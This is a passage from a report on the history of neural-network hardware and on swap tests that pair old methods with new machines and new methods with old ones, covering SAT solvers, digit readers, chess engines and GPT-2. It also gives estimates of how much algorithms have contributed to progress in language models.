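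The 901 million figure also makes GF11 look faster at learning than it was, because the machine changed its weights only once in each pass through 12,022 examples. NETtalk learns in about ten passes if the weights change after every example, which is some 120,000 changes, whereas GF11 made only ten changes in ten passes. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that changing the weights every 512 examples would cut the speed to about 180 million, and they thought it conceivable that slower machines would learn NETtalk sooner.

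GF11 was limited more by its memory than by its speed. Each processor had to store the weights, the current changes and the previous changes, so no network could have more than about 175,000 weights. A program that spread a single network over all the processors might have held 100 million weights, but it would have required far more communication. IBM physicists later used the machine for its original purpose. IBM's best-known AI projects of those years, the chess computer Deep Blue and the translation system Candide, did not use neural networks.

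### Neural chips

Chips designed for neural networks went on sale at about the same time. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer designers, lists more than twenty such chips and machines, built by companies and universities in the United States, Europe and Japan, and describes many features that designers now use again. MANTRA I, from Switzerland, had a grid of up to 40 by 40 small processors that passed numbers to their neighbours. Google's Tensor Processing Unit works on the same principle. So people did try to build the right kind of digital computer before the 2010s.

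Intel's ETANN was the best-known analog chip. It had 64 units and 10,240 weights, stored as trapped electric charge, and could process 2 billion connections a second. It could not train itself, so a separate computer calculated the weight changes and wrote them to the chip. Because the chip was used during training, the learned weights could make up for some of the differences between its circuits.

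Mark Holler, one of ETANN's designers, compared it with eight rival designs in *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems*. He found that only three of the nine could learn on the chip, and none had yet been proven in a real application. One of the three was a Mitsubishi research chip with 28,000 analog weights. It made 1.4 billion weight changes a second, but its weights faded and needed constant refreshing.

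Holler's main complaint was that the chips had far too few weights for their speed. ETANN could run through its whole network in five millionths of a second, so it could use each weight nearly 200,000 times a second. He estimated that a brain uses each weight about 100 times a second, and that an ordinary computer uses each word of memory about once a second. Speech and vision need large networks, but they don't need answers as quickly as ETANN could give them. Holler asked for a machine with 10 million weights and a speed of only 1 billion connections a second, which would match his estimate for the brain. His reasons for treating the brain's ratio as the ideal are speculative, but ETANN's memory was plainly too small for anything like a language model.

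The most flexible of the nine was CNAPS, a digital chip from a small Oregon company called Adaptive Solutions. *CNAPS* (Hammerstrom and Tahara, 1991) describes a chip an inch square that had 11 million transistors and used 4 watts. Manufacturing faults were common on a chip this large, so the company put 80 processors on it and used 64 that worked. Each of the 64 had its own 4 kilobytes of memory, enough for 2,048 16-bit weights, or 131,072 on the whole chip.

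CNAPS was programmable and could train networks by itself. A single chip learned NETtalk from 76,700 examples in about six seconds, and four chips could make 1.07 billion weight changes a second. In *Back Propagation Implementation on the Adaptive Solutions CNAPS Neurocomputer Chip*, McCartor used a simulation of the hardware to calculate that eight chips could make 2.38 billion. His program changed the weights after every example, unlike the one on GF11. Adaptive Solutions reported that its chips could read 400 printed Japanese characters a second, and physicists used CNAPS boards to pick out interesting collisions in a particle accelerator. CNAPS was off the market by the end of the decade.

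IBM's own neural chip, the ZISC036, came from its French microelectronics business around 1994. ZISC stood for "zero instruction set computer", because the chip ran no program. It had 36 cells, each storing one example of up to 64 bytes, for a total capacity of 2,304 bytes. When a new input arrived, all the cells compared it with their examples at once, and the chip gave the category of the closest one. It learned by storing more examples, which is quick and simple, but it had no layers and no backpropagation. Users could connect several chips. IBM later made a version with 78 cells and ended production in 2001.

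The table compares training speeds. The last column gives the time each machine would need for Warp's road-following job if it ran at the speed it reached on its own benchmark.

| Machine | Million connections per second in training | Time for the road-following job |
|---|---|---|
| VAX 780 minicomputer | 0.027 | 90 days |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | 7 | 8 hours |
| Warp, 1988 | 17 | 3.4 hours |
| CM-2, Zhang and colleagues' program | 40 | 1.5 hours |
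| IBM GF11, 1989 | 901 | 4 minutes |
| CNAPS, four chips, 1991 | 1,067 | 3 minutes |

Four CNAPS chips on a board thus matched a room-sized experimental supercomputer within two years, which is a strong argument for special digital hardware. But GF11 was excellent for neural networks even though it was not designed for them.

### Why the speeds were misleading

Users got much less out of these machines than the table suggests. In the mid-1990s Paolo Ienne and colleagues trained a small network on two commercial neural-network computers. The network learned well after a reasonable programming effort, but Misra and Saha report that most training runs were slower than on an ordinary workstation or only moderately faster.

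Part of the explanation is that a machine can change weights quickly and still learn slowly. Misra and Saha describe a measure by Cornu and Ienne that multiplies a machine's raw speedup by a factor for how its restrictions affect learning. Suppose a special computer changes weights 50 times as fast as a workstation, but needs ten times as many changes because of its low precision or infrequent updates. The real speedup is then five. If the network is also too small to divide among all the processors, and only a fifth of them are kept busy, the special computer learns no faster than the workstation.

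Small networks were a poor test of hardware meant for large ones, and two machines are a small sample. Even so, most buyers had small problems, and they could get a faster workstation every year or two without rewriting their programs. Misra and Saha, who were enthusiastic about neural hardware, still described its commercial adoption as relatively slow after two decades.

Some of the people who made the chips also thought speed was not enough. Hammerstrom and Rehfuss (1993), in *Neurocomputing hardware*, argued that commercial systems needed to capture more context and knowledge. They cited an Apple handwriting reader that improved when it used context as well as the shapes of letters. They expected the networks for such knowledge to have few connections and little activity at any moment, and saw fundamental limits on how efficiently either digital or analog chips could run them. Language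 models of the 2020s do capture context, but mostly with large, dense tables of weights, which digital chips handle very well, and nobody knew in 1993 that hardware should be built for this kind of network.

### What the chips of 1991 could have trained

It is worth asking how far the best of this hardware would have gone with unlimited orders and today's knowledge. The following estimate is this report's own arithmetic. It counts six FLOP per connection, which is the upper bound, and a year of continuous work. For GF11 this gives

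901 × 10⁶ × 6 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual estimates. GF11 would have needed about 12,000 years to do that much computation.

A four-chip CNAPS board was slightly faster than GF11 and small enough to order in bulk. Ten thousand boards would have given

10⁴ × 1.07 × 10⁹ × 6 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²¹ FLOP

in a year, about as much as GPT-2 needed. The 40,000 chips would have used only 160 kilowatts. If each board had cost $10,000, which is an assumption, the total would have been $100 million. A government could have paid that in 1991.

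But GPT-2 is not human-like AI. Its writing was fluent but soon became incoherent. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, like the one that MIT FutureTech priced, takes 50,000 times as much calculation as GPT-2 did, or 500 million boards for a year. At the same assumed price, the boards would have cost $5 trillion, most of the annual output of the United States at the time, and their chips alone would have used 8 gigawatts. Special digital hardware could therefore have made a model like GPT-2 possible surprisingly early, but not a model like those of 2026.

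Even the GPT-2 result is too generous, because it counts only arithmetic.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and a four-chip board had memory for about 524,000. One copy of the model would have filled nearly 2,900 boards, with no room for the other data that training has to store.

*Communication.* The speed of 1.07 billion is for networks that fit on one board. A network spread over thousands of boards would have had to send signals between them constantly, through connections that carried 20 million bytes per second. In a bad arrangement, GF11 lost more than half its speed when it went from 128 to 512 processors, and this system would have had 2.5 million.

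*Precision.* CNAPS stored weights between −8 and 8 in steps of about 0.00024, which McCartor reports was precise enough for the benchmarks of the day. Many of the weight changes made in training a large language model are smaller than one step, so the chip would have rounded them to zero unless the programmers found a workaround.

GPT-2 learned from about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. GF11's whole disk system was designed to hold 4.5 gigabytes, and very few web pages existed in 1991.

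The calculation assumes that the sponsor knew about the transformer and that a much bigger network would be worth the money. Researchers at the time were training networks with a few thousand to a million weights, and none of their results suggested that a network with a billion weights would write essays.

A sponsor could have bought more boards to make up for slow communication, and perhaps for the lack of memory, but could not have closed the last two gaps by spending more money.

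### A cat-sized cortex and TrueNorth

IBM returned to the subject in the 2000s with a group under Dharmendra Modha. In 2009 the group simulated a network of 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, more than the cortex of a cat has. It used Dawn, an IBM Blue Gene/P computer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The simulation ran hundreds of times slower than a real brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had worked with IBM on another brain simulation, objected that the simulated neurons were far too simple for a comparison with a cat.

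The model produced waves of activity like those in a real cortex, but it showed none of a cat's behavior. It was the size of a brain and its synapses changed with activity, but nobody knew how to connect such a network or what to teach it. Dawn was rated at about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At a quarter of that speed, it could have done the arithmetic for training GPT-2 in about six months, ten years before OpenAI did. It is therefore hard to argue that IBM lacked the hardware for a useful language model in 2009.

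The group next designed a chip called TrueNorth, with money from the US defence research agency. IBM announced it in 2014. It had 5.4 billion transistors, a million spiking neurons and 256 million synapses, and it typically used about 70 milliwatts, thousands of times less than a GPU. Each of its 4,096 cores kept its synapses beside its neurons, so the chip had no single channel between processor and memory. The synapses were very crude, because each was either on or off and each neuron could give them only four different strengths.

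TrueNorth could not learn, so in 2016 IBM researchers trained image-recognition networks on ordinary hardware, using a form of backpropagation adapted to the chip's restrictions, and then copied the trained networks to the chip. It classified between 1,200 and 2,600 images a second on less than a third of a watt, with accuracy close to the best of the time on several tests. This was a success for low-power recognition, but as a route to earlier AI the chip had the same weakness as the analog chips of 1990, because its networks still had to be trained on another computer. Lawrence Livermore bought a system with 16 of the chips and the US Air Force bought one with 64, but TrueNorth never became a mass-market product.

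### Loihi and NorthPole

Intel's Loihi, a spiking chip from 2017, has about 130,000 neurons and 130 million synapses. It can learn by changing a synapse according to the recent activity of the two neurons it connects, much as Hebb proposed. Such local rules suit small tasks, like learning to recognise a new smell or gesture from a few examples. No one has used them to train anything like a large language model. In a 2021 review of their results, Intel's researchers found large energy savings on some optimisation problems and on networks that use the timing of spikes, but little or no benefit for ordinary deep networks.

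Intel released a second version of its Loihi chip, Loihi 2, in 2021, and has supplied both versions mainly to research partners. In 2024 it built Hala Point for Sandia National Laboratories using 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. The machine has 1.15 billion neurons, which made it the largest neuromorphic system up to then, and it draws at most 2,600 watts. In 2025 researchers trained a specially designed language model with 370 million weights on conventional hardware, then ran it on a Loihi 2 chip. They estimated that it ran up to three times as fast as a comparable model on a small GPU and used half the energy.

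Modha's group at IBM stopped using spikes. Its NorthPole chip, presented in 2023, is digital and does ordinary arithmetic on low-precision numbers. It still follows the brain in placing memory next to the arithmetic circuits throughout the chip, and a running network never has to fetch a weight from outside. On a standard image-recognition test, it did 25 times as much work per joule as a GPU made with the same generation of manufacturing technology.

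A drawback of this design is that the whole model has to fit in the chips' own memory, about 200 megabytes per chip. In 2024 IBM spread a language model with 3 billion weights over 16 NorthPole cards. The system produced more than 28,000 words or parts of words a second, and each user waited less than a thousandth of a second between one and the next. In November 2025 IBM described a rack of 288 cards that served a model with 8 billion weights to many users at once and used about 30 kilowatts. The leading models of 2026 are far larger, so they would need many such racks.

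NorthPole runs neural networks but does not train them. Spyre, the AI accelerator that IBM began selling to its mainframe customers in 2025, is a different digital design that also mainly runs trained models. For training, IBM uses the same chips as most of the industry. The 8-billion-weight model in the NorthPole rack belongs to IBM's Granite family, which IBM trained on Nvidia H100s.

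## New methods on old machines and old methods on new ones

Nobody attempted the training runs estimated for GF11 and CNAPS, but several people have run the swap test on a smaller scale, using recent methods on old machines or old methods on recent ones.

### A swap in both directions

The most complete test used SAT (satisfiability) solvers rather than neural networks. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with many variables and looks for a way to set each one to true or false so that the whole formula is true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 PC and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average number solved.

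| | Computer of 1999 | Computer of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers of 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers of 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. The two combinations tie at 124 formulas if we instead count every formula that at least one of the three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

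New solvers alone added 41 formulas and new hardware alone added 27, but together they added 138. The interaction between them therefore accounts for 70 formulas, much more than the difference of 14 between their separate effects. As in Lewontin's problem of the wall, about half of the increase can't be credited to either cause separately.

The split also depends on the formulas. Fichte and colleagues chose a set that was hard but not hopeless for both sides, and rejected a set from the early 1990s because a modern solver solved nearly every formula in it in under a second. The newest solver, MapleSat19, won the 2019 competition and solved the most formulas on the 2019 server (195), but it solved only 77 on the 1999 PC, where a solver from 2016 solved 106. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it to modern machines.

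### Handwritten digits

In 1989 LeCun's team trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation.

Karpathy rebuilt this network in 2022 and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank images from MNIST, a later collection of handwritten digits, to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test images, against 102 for the original. He then added newer methods one after another without changing the network's size or its training images.

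| Method added | Passes through the training images | Errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| None (methods of 1989) | 23 | 82 |
| Treating the outputs as probabilities, with a matching measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| Adam, a rule that sets the step size separately for each weight | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting each image by up to one point | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, which blanks out random signals during training, and a simpler rule for each unit | 80 | 32 |

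These are all small changes to a program. The improved network runs as fast as the original but needs more passes through the data to train, and Karpathy estimated that training would have taken the Sun workstation almost 12 days instead of three. He seems to have judged each change on the same 2,007 test images, which makes the result look a little better than it is but cannot explain a fall from 82 errors to 32.

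More training images also helped. With 50,000 of them, the 1989 methods made 54 errors and the newer ones made 24. Karpathy suggests that LeCun's team could have done this by labelling more images, but they would also have needed much more computer time. His run with the old methods made 100 passes through the 50,000 images. That is about 30 times as much training as in 1989, and would have taken about three months on their Sun computer.

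After that he ran out of easy improvements. A transformer for images did worse than the 1989 network when built at about the same size. He noted that many of the other inventions of those 33 years become useful only in much larger networks, so further progress in 1989 would eventually have required a bigger computer.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tried an old method on new hardware in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They used backpropagation much as researchers had in the 1980s, on a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The new elements were the network's size, 12 million weights in six layers, and the graphics card they trained it on. After 114.5 hours of training, it misclassified 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, a record low. More complicated methods had misclassified 39 and 40. A difference of four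 images could easily be luck, so it is safer to conclude that the plain method had caught up with them.

The card trained networks 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor of the time, which would have needed about six months for the run. A processor from the late 1990s was at least 20 times slower still and would have needed more than ten years. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the four researchers, repeated in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) that the record was due mainly to computing power.

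Part of the method was newer, though. Cireşan and colleagues stretched, rotated and warped the training images afresh on every pass, so the network was hardly ever trained on the same image twice. The warping dates from 2003, when a network with a single layer of 800 units between input and output already made only 70 errors per 10,000 images. The larger network and faster hardware account for the drop from about 70 errors to 35, but the earlier drop to 70 came partly from the idea of warping the images. Karpathy's largest single improvement also came from altering the images, though he used much simpler shifts.

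The experiment also showed that backpropagation could train deep plain networks without first preparing them one layer at a time, which many researchers had thought necessary. Such networks had seemed to work no better than shallow ones. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that the networks just needed more training, but nobody could test this while a run took months.

### Deep Blue and the chess programs that followed

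Chess allows a much longer comparison. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores each position it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent.

In its 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue did most of its search in special hardware. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes 30 ordinary processors controlling 480 chess chips that Hsu had designed. In a search 12 half-moves deep, the processors handled the first eight and the chips handled the last four, which contain over 99 per cent of the positions. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, whereas a July 1997 magazine article, *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, gives 15,000 to 20,000 for a leading PC program.

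Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the work one of Deep Blue's chips did on a single position. That makes Deep Blue equivalent to about 8 million MIPS, more than twice the figure Moravec used. But speed had not been enough in 1996, when an earlier Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games and then lost the last two after he had found its weaknesses. For the rematch, Hsu's team made chess knowledge their first priority and speed their second. They put as much knowledge as they could on a new chip and designed it so that they could change the importance of each feature of a position between games.

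Deep Blue also relied on an old algorithm, alpha-beta pruning. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can skip all the other replies to that move. If it always tries the best moves first, it can examine N positions and get the same result as a plain search of up to N² positions. The gain is therefore scale-dependent. Deep Blue examined nearly 40 billion positions per move, so pruning could have reduced the number it had to examine by a factor of up to 40 billion. On a computer that has time for only 10,000 positions, the factor is at most 10,000.

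Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how slow a computer could be and still play chess at Kasparov's level with a modern program. A hardware overhang exists when current hardware could do more with better algorithms. Hippke used Stockfish 8, a 2016 program without a neural network, had it play thousands of games against slower versions of itself and against older programs, and worked out its Elo rating at each speed. Kasparov's rating was about 2850, and a player rated 200 above an opponent is expected to score about three quarters of the points in a match. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), a speed available in 1994 on a desktop computer with a 486 chip.

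A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) revised the date. Hippke now used measurements of how many positions Stockfish 8 examines per second on old PCs, instead of converting from MIPS, and estimated that it would have reached Kasparov's level in 1997. PC programs actually reached that level in about 2006, when, according to AI Impacts, Rybka passed the best human rating.

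The revised date may be too cautious. By Hippke's figures, Stockfish 8 must examine roughly 80,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2850. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 a second, so it would have needed 13 seconds, and players in the Kasparov match had about three minutes. Even a 1989 PC, at 1,000 positions a second, would have finished in time. But ratings from games between computers may not carry over exactly to a match with Kasparov, and Hippke allowed that his speeds for the oldest machines could be off by a factor of a few. He also gave the program more memory than those machines had, though memory seems to matter little.

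If we take 1997 as the date, the better program would have let a PC reach Kasparov's level about nine years sooner. Deep Blue's special hardware gave IBM a similar gain, since Deep Blue reached that level nine years before ordinary PC programs did.

### Old chess programs on new computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano asked for tests of old chess engines on new computers as well as new engines on old computers. He expected a new engine's advantage over an old one to be much larger when measured at today's level of play than at the older level, because programmers adapt their methods to the computers they have.

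In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6 on a modern computer against the latest Stockfish. Rebel 6, from a family of programs that won a computer world championship in 1992, lost all 1,000 games. Stockfish was clearly stronger, but the size of the gap can't be measured from a match in which one program loses every game.

Hippke compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older one needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, while a good PC processor had become about eight times faster. Giving the old version the faster processor closed between 30 and 50 per cent of the gap in ratings, so algorithms account for the other 50 to 70 per cent. The games were very fast, and slower ones might give a different split.

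*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) seems to contradict this. It found that in chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold rise in computing power went with a gain of 242 rating points, and that differences in computing power explained 88 per cent of the differences in rating. But methods improved over the same decades, and these figures include the effect of any improvements in methods that kept pace with hardware. The effect of computing power also varies within a single program. In Hippke's tests of Stockfish 8, cutting computing power to an eighth lowered the rating by 62 points at the highest speeds and by 813 at the lowest.

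### Whether Stockfish owes its strength to modern computers

A programmer in 1995 probably could not have produced Stockfish 8, even though a computer of the time could have run it. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other on volunteers' computers, according to the *Get involved* page on its website. They also tune its numerical settings automatically, which is a crude form of training. Fishtest's *Creating my first test* describes a procedure in which the system nudges the settings in opposite directions, plays two games between the resulting versions, and moves the settings slightly towards the winner's.

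Most changes to a chess program add only a few rating points, and distinguishing such a gain from luck takes tens of thousands of games. At a minute each, 40,000 games take one processor four weeks. A team in the 1990s could have run a few such tests, but not nearly as many as went into Stockfish. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers had gained by using more compute than was available in the old period, and Hippke's tests did not do that. A programmer in 1995 who had only a description of Stockfish's methods would have written a weaker program, though nobody has measured how much weaker.

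The problem is worse for programs that use neural networks. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) finds a jump in Stockfish's efficiency in 2020, when its developers added a small network to judge positions. The 2021 version in Hippke's comparison has such a network, so part of its 32-fold advantage comes from computation already done to train the network. A commenter on Christiano's question gave a more extreme example from Go. KataGo, running on one processor core with hardly any search, plays better than older programs can on large clusters, because the computation went into training its network beforehand.

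### Running a finished model and training a new one

In June 2026, Opus and Lu reported running a modern language model on a workstation with a 2011 graphics card (*A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6 GB 2011 GPU*). The model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). Opus and Lu removed half of the model's interchangeable sections and rounded each weight to 4 bits. This reduced the model to 10.5 gigabytes, still too large for the card's 6 gigabytes of memory, so the weights stayed in the computer's main memory. The card processed the user's text, taking 37.5 seconds for 947 tokens. The computer's ordinary processors, also of an old design, generated the answer at 8.6 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

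A month later, *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026) described an assistant running entirely on the same kind of card. So a computer that a laboratory could buy in 2011 was fast enough to run a capable 2026 model. This supports a moderate form of McCarthy's view, that a finished mind could run on modest hardware.

It is much weaker evidence about when anyone could have built such a model, because the trained weights bring an enormous past calculation with them. Suppose the model learned from 30 trillion tokens, a plausible number for a model of its kind. At six FLOP for each weight in use, training took

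6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP,

which the 2011 card, at its full speed of 10¹² FLOP/s, would need about 17,000 years to do. Removing sections and rounding weights doesn't help either, because both start from a model that somebody has already trained.

Training on the old machine itself is a stricter test. *ATTN/11* (2026), by the programmer dbrll, describes training a very small transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The network has 1,216 weights and learns to reverse a row of eight digits. A transformer suits this task because its central operation, attention, lets it learn which input positions matter for each output position. Here the first output digit has to come from the last input position, whatever digit is there.

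The first version, written in Fortran, would have needed about 6.5 hours to learn the task. Setting the step size separately for three groups of weights cut this to 2.5 hours. The final version, in machine-level code with whole-number arithmetic, took 5.5 minutes. It looks up exponentials in a table instead of calculating them, and it stores each weight as a 32-bit number but uses a rounded copy to calculate the output. Small changes can therefore add up in the full number instead of rounding to zero. CNAPS would have needed this sort of workaround for a language model.

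After 350 training steps the network reversed all ten of its test rows. There are 100 million possible rows, so it had learned the rule rather than memorised the answers. This shows that no part of the transformer's basic method needs a modern computer. But dbrll knew in advance that the method works, tested the arithmetic on a modern machine first and had help from AI tools. A programmer in 1975 could have reversed the digits with a few lines of code, so had no reason to train a network to do it. The run took roughly 20 million arithmetic operations, or 60,000 a second. At that speed, the language model with a billion weights from the start of this report would take about 60 million years to train.

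### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

Between these extremes is a model that was worth having and that an old supercomputer might have trained. The blogger dynomight proposed GPT-2 and IBM's BlueGene/L, the world's fastest computer from 2004 to 2008, which cost $290 million. Taking 10²¹ FLOP for the training and 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the machine's speed in November 2005 gives

10²¹ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

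Both numbers need checking. Dynomight lists four estimates of GPT-2's training compute, from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The lowest assumes only one pass through the training text, but the model made several, so the true figure is probably nearer the highest.

The speed is below the machine's theoretical maximum, which TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) gives as 3.67 × 10¹⁴. BlueGene/L reached 2.8 × 10¹⁴ on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a huge set of equations and suits supercomputers well. InformationWeek's *IBM Supercomputer Hits New Top Speed As Competition Looms* reports that, on a real simulation of metal solidifying, it sustained 1.015 × 10¹⁴, or 28 per cent of the maximum, for more than seven hours. The last column of the table uses 10 per cent, in case the network had been hard to divide up.

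| Compute to train GPT-2, in FLOP | At Linpack speed | At the speed of the metal simulation | At 10 per cent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 8 days | 22 days | 2 months |
| 8 × 10²⁰ | 33 days | 3 months | 8 months |
| 10²¹ | 41 days | 4 months | 10 months |
| 2.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 months | 9 months | 2.2 years |

A realistic estimate is therefore four to nine months. Training a transformer is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, as Linpack does, so skilled programmers might have done better.

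Memory was an obstacle on CNAPS but would have been only a nuisance on Blue Gene/L. TechRadar's *Blue Gene /L retains top supercomputer title* lists 32 terabytes for 131,072 processor cores, or about 250 megabytes each. Training GPT-2 takes some 24 gigabytes for the weights and the numbers stored with them, plus room for the signals passing through the network. If 256 cores had shared each copy of the model, the machine would have held 512 copies. After every step, the copies would have needed to add up their weight changes, as GF11's processors did. Each core would have had about 23 megabytes of changes to combine, which would have taken little time compared with the roughly 45 seconds of arithmetic per step. The traffic between the cores within each copy is harder to estimate and might have taken longer.

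The hardware for GPT-2 existed about 14 years before the model did. But researchers in 2005 lacked the transformer, Adam and much else, and one of Dynomight's readers doubted that they could have collected enough text. Dynomight's explanation for the delay is that nobody could tell whether such a project would work or what it would cost.

### How the answer changes with the size of the task

The next table applies the same arithmetic to the other experiments and to two larger models. The figures for the 1990 supercomputer use a quarter of its rated speed, which is generous, since the Cray-2 reached a much smaller fraction of its rated speed on neural networks. The figures for BlueGene/L use the speed it reached in the metal simulation. The table does not account for memory limits.

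| Trained with today's knowledge | FLOP | Supercomputer of 1990 | BlueGene/L, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reversal (dbrll) | 2 × 10⁷ | under a second | under a second |
| LeCun's digit reader, improved (Karpathy) | 2 × 10¹¹ | 5 minutes | under a second |
| Large digit reader (Cireşan and colleagues) | 10¹⁶ | 5 months | 2 minutes |
| GPT-2 | 10²¹ | 42,000 years | 4 months |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 13 million years | 97 years |
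| Run that MIT FutureTech priced | 10²⁶ | 4 billion years | 31,000 years |

With today's knowledge, researchers in 1990 would have built better digit readers almost immediately, and much better chess programs, but no useful language model. In 2005, they could have trained GPT-2. GPT-3 would still have been impractical, because training it would have taken about a decade even on ten machines like BlueGene/L.

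The effect of swapping hardware also depends on the size of the task. With a graphics card from 2008, a method from the 1980s read digits about as well as any method then known, while Rebel on a modern computer lost every game to Stockfish. For language, researchers have compared older kinds of network with the transformer at equal compute, but nobody has trained a network the size of GPT-3 with the methods of 1989. Such an attempt would probably fail at first, because many of the inventions that made no difference to Karpathy's small network keep training stable in large ones.

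Researchers in 1989 with modern hardware would at least have found this out quickly. Karpathy's laptop could repeat LeCun's training run 960 times in a day. The same runs would have taken the Sun workstation nearly eight years.

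## How much of the progress came from better algorithms

Tests on old machines cover one task at a time. For language models, several groups have tried to measure all the algorithmic progress over a period by working out how much compute the better methods saved.

### A gain that can grow with scale

Developers judge a language model by its loss on text it has not seen. The model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty about the next one. A loss of 4 is a perplexity of about 55. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some minimum loss, called the floor.

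The compute-equivalent gain can vary with scale, so it is a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss, the new one needs C/f(C).

Experiments show that the part of the loss above the floor falls roughly as a power of compute. Suppose it is A × C⁻ᵃ for the old method and B × C⁻ᵇ for the new one. The two are equal when

A × C⁻ᵃ = B × (C/f)⁻ᵇ,

and solving for f gives

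f = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b).

If a and b are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same for any amount of compute. If the new curve is steeper (b is larger than a), the gain grows with C. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, it grows as the square root of C, so a hundred times more compute makes the gain from the same invention ten times as large.

Such gains are common in computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems with a million items, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families had improved faster than hardware, and better algorithms mattered more as problems got larger.

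### A 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues gathered published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They fitted a formula in which the loss depends on the number of weights and the amount of training text, with each weight and each word counting for slightly more every year. They used that yearly increase to measure algorithmic progress, and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

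Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold over the period, while the compute used for training grew about ten-million-fold. Algorithms therefore contributed 4.3 factors of ten and compute contributed 7, which makes the algorithms' share about 38 per cent. Ho and colleagues also concluded that compute had contributed more than algorithms.

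The total is very uncertain. At one halving every eight months, a 22,000-fold saving takes about 115 months. Ho and colleagues' 95 per cent range for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months. Over 115 months, a halving time of 14 months would give a saving of only about 300-fold, while one of 5 months would give about 8 million-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument by Whitfill that the estimate may be about ten times too high, because newer methods tend to appear in models that also use more compute.

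A bigger problem for the question of old computers is that the formula gives a new method the same advantage at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the curves could differ in steepness, and these fitted the data almost as well, so we can't tell from their data whether progress came from a steady stream of improvements that help at every scale or from a few that help mainly on large computers.

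### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find out where the 22,000-fold saving came from. They began with a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern part at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 |
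| AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight | One step size for all the weights | 1.67 |
| Marking word order by rotating the signals | Adding a fixed wave pattern to them | 1.44 |
| A newer rule for the units (SwiGLU) | The rule used in GPT-2 (GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler way of rescaling | The standard way | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the step size | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

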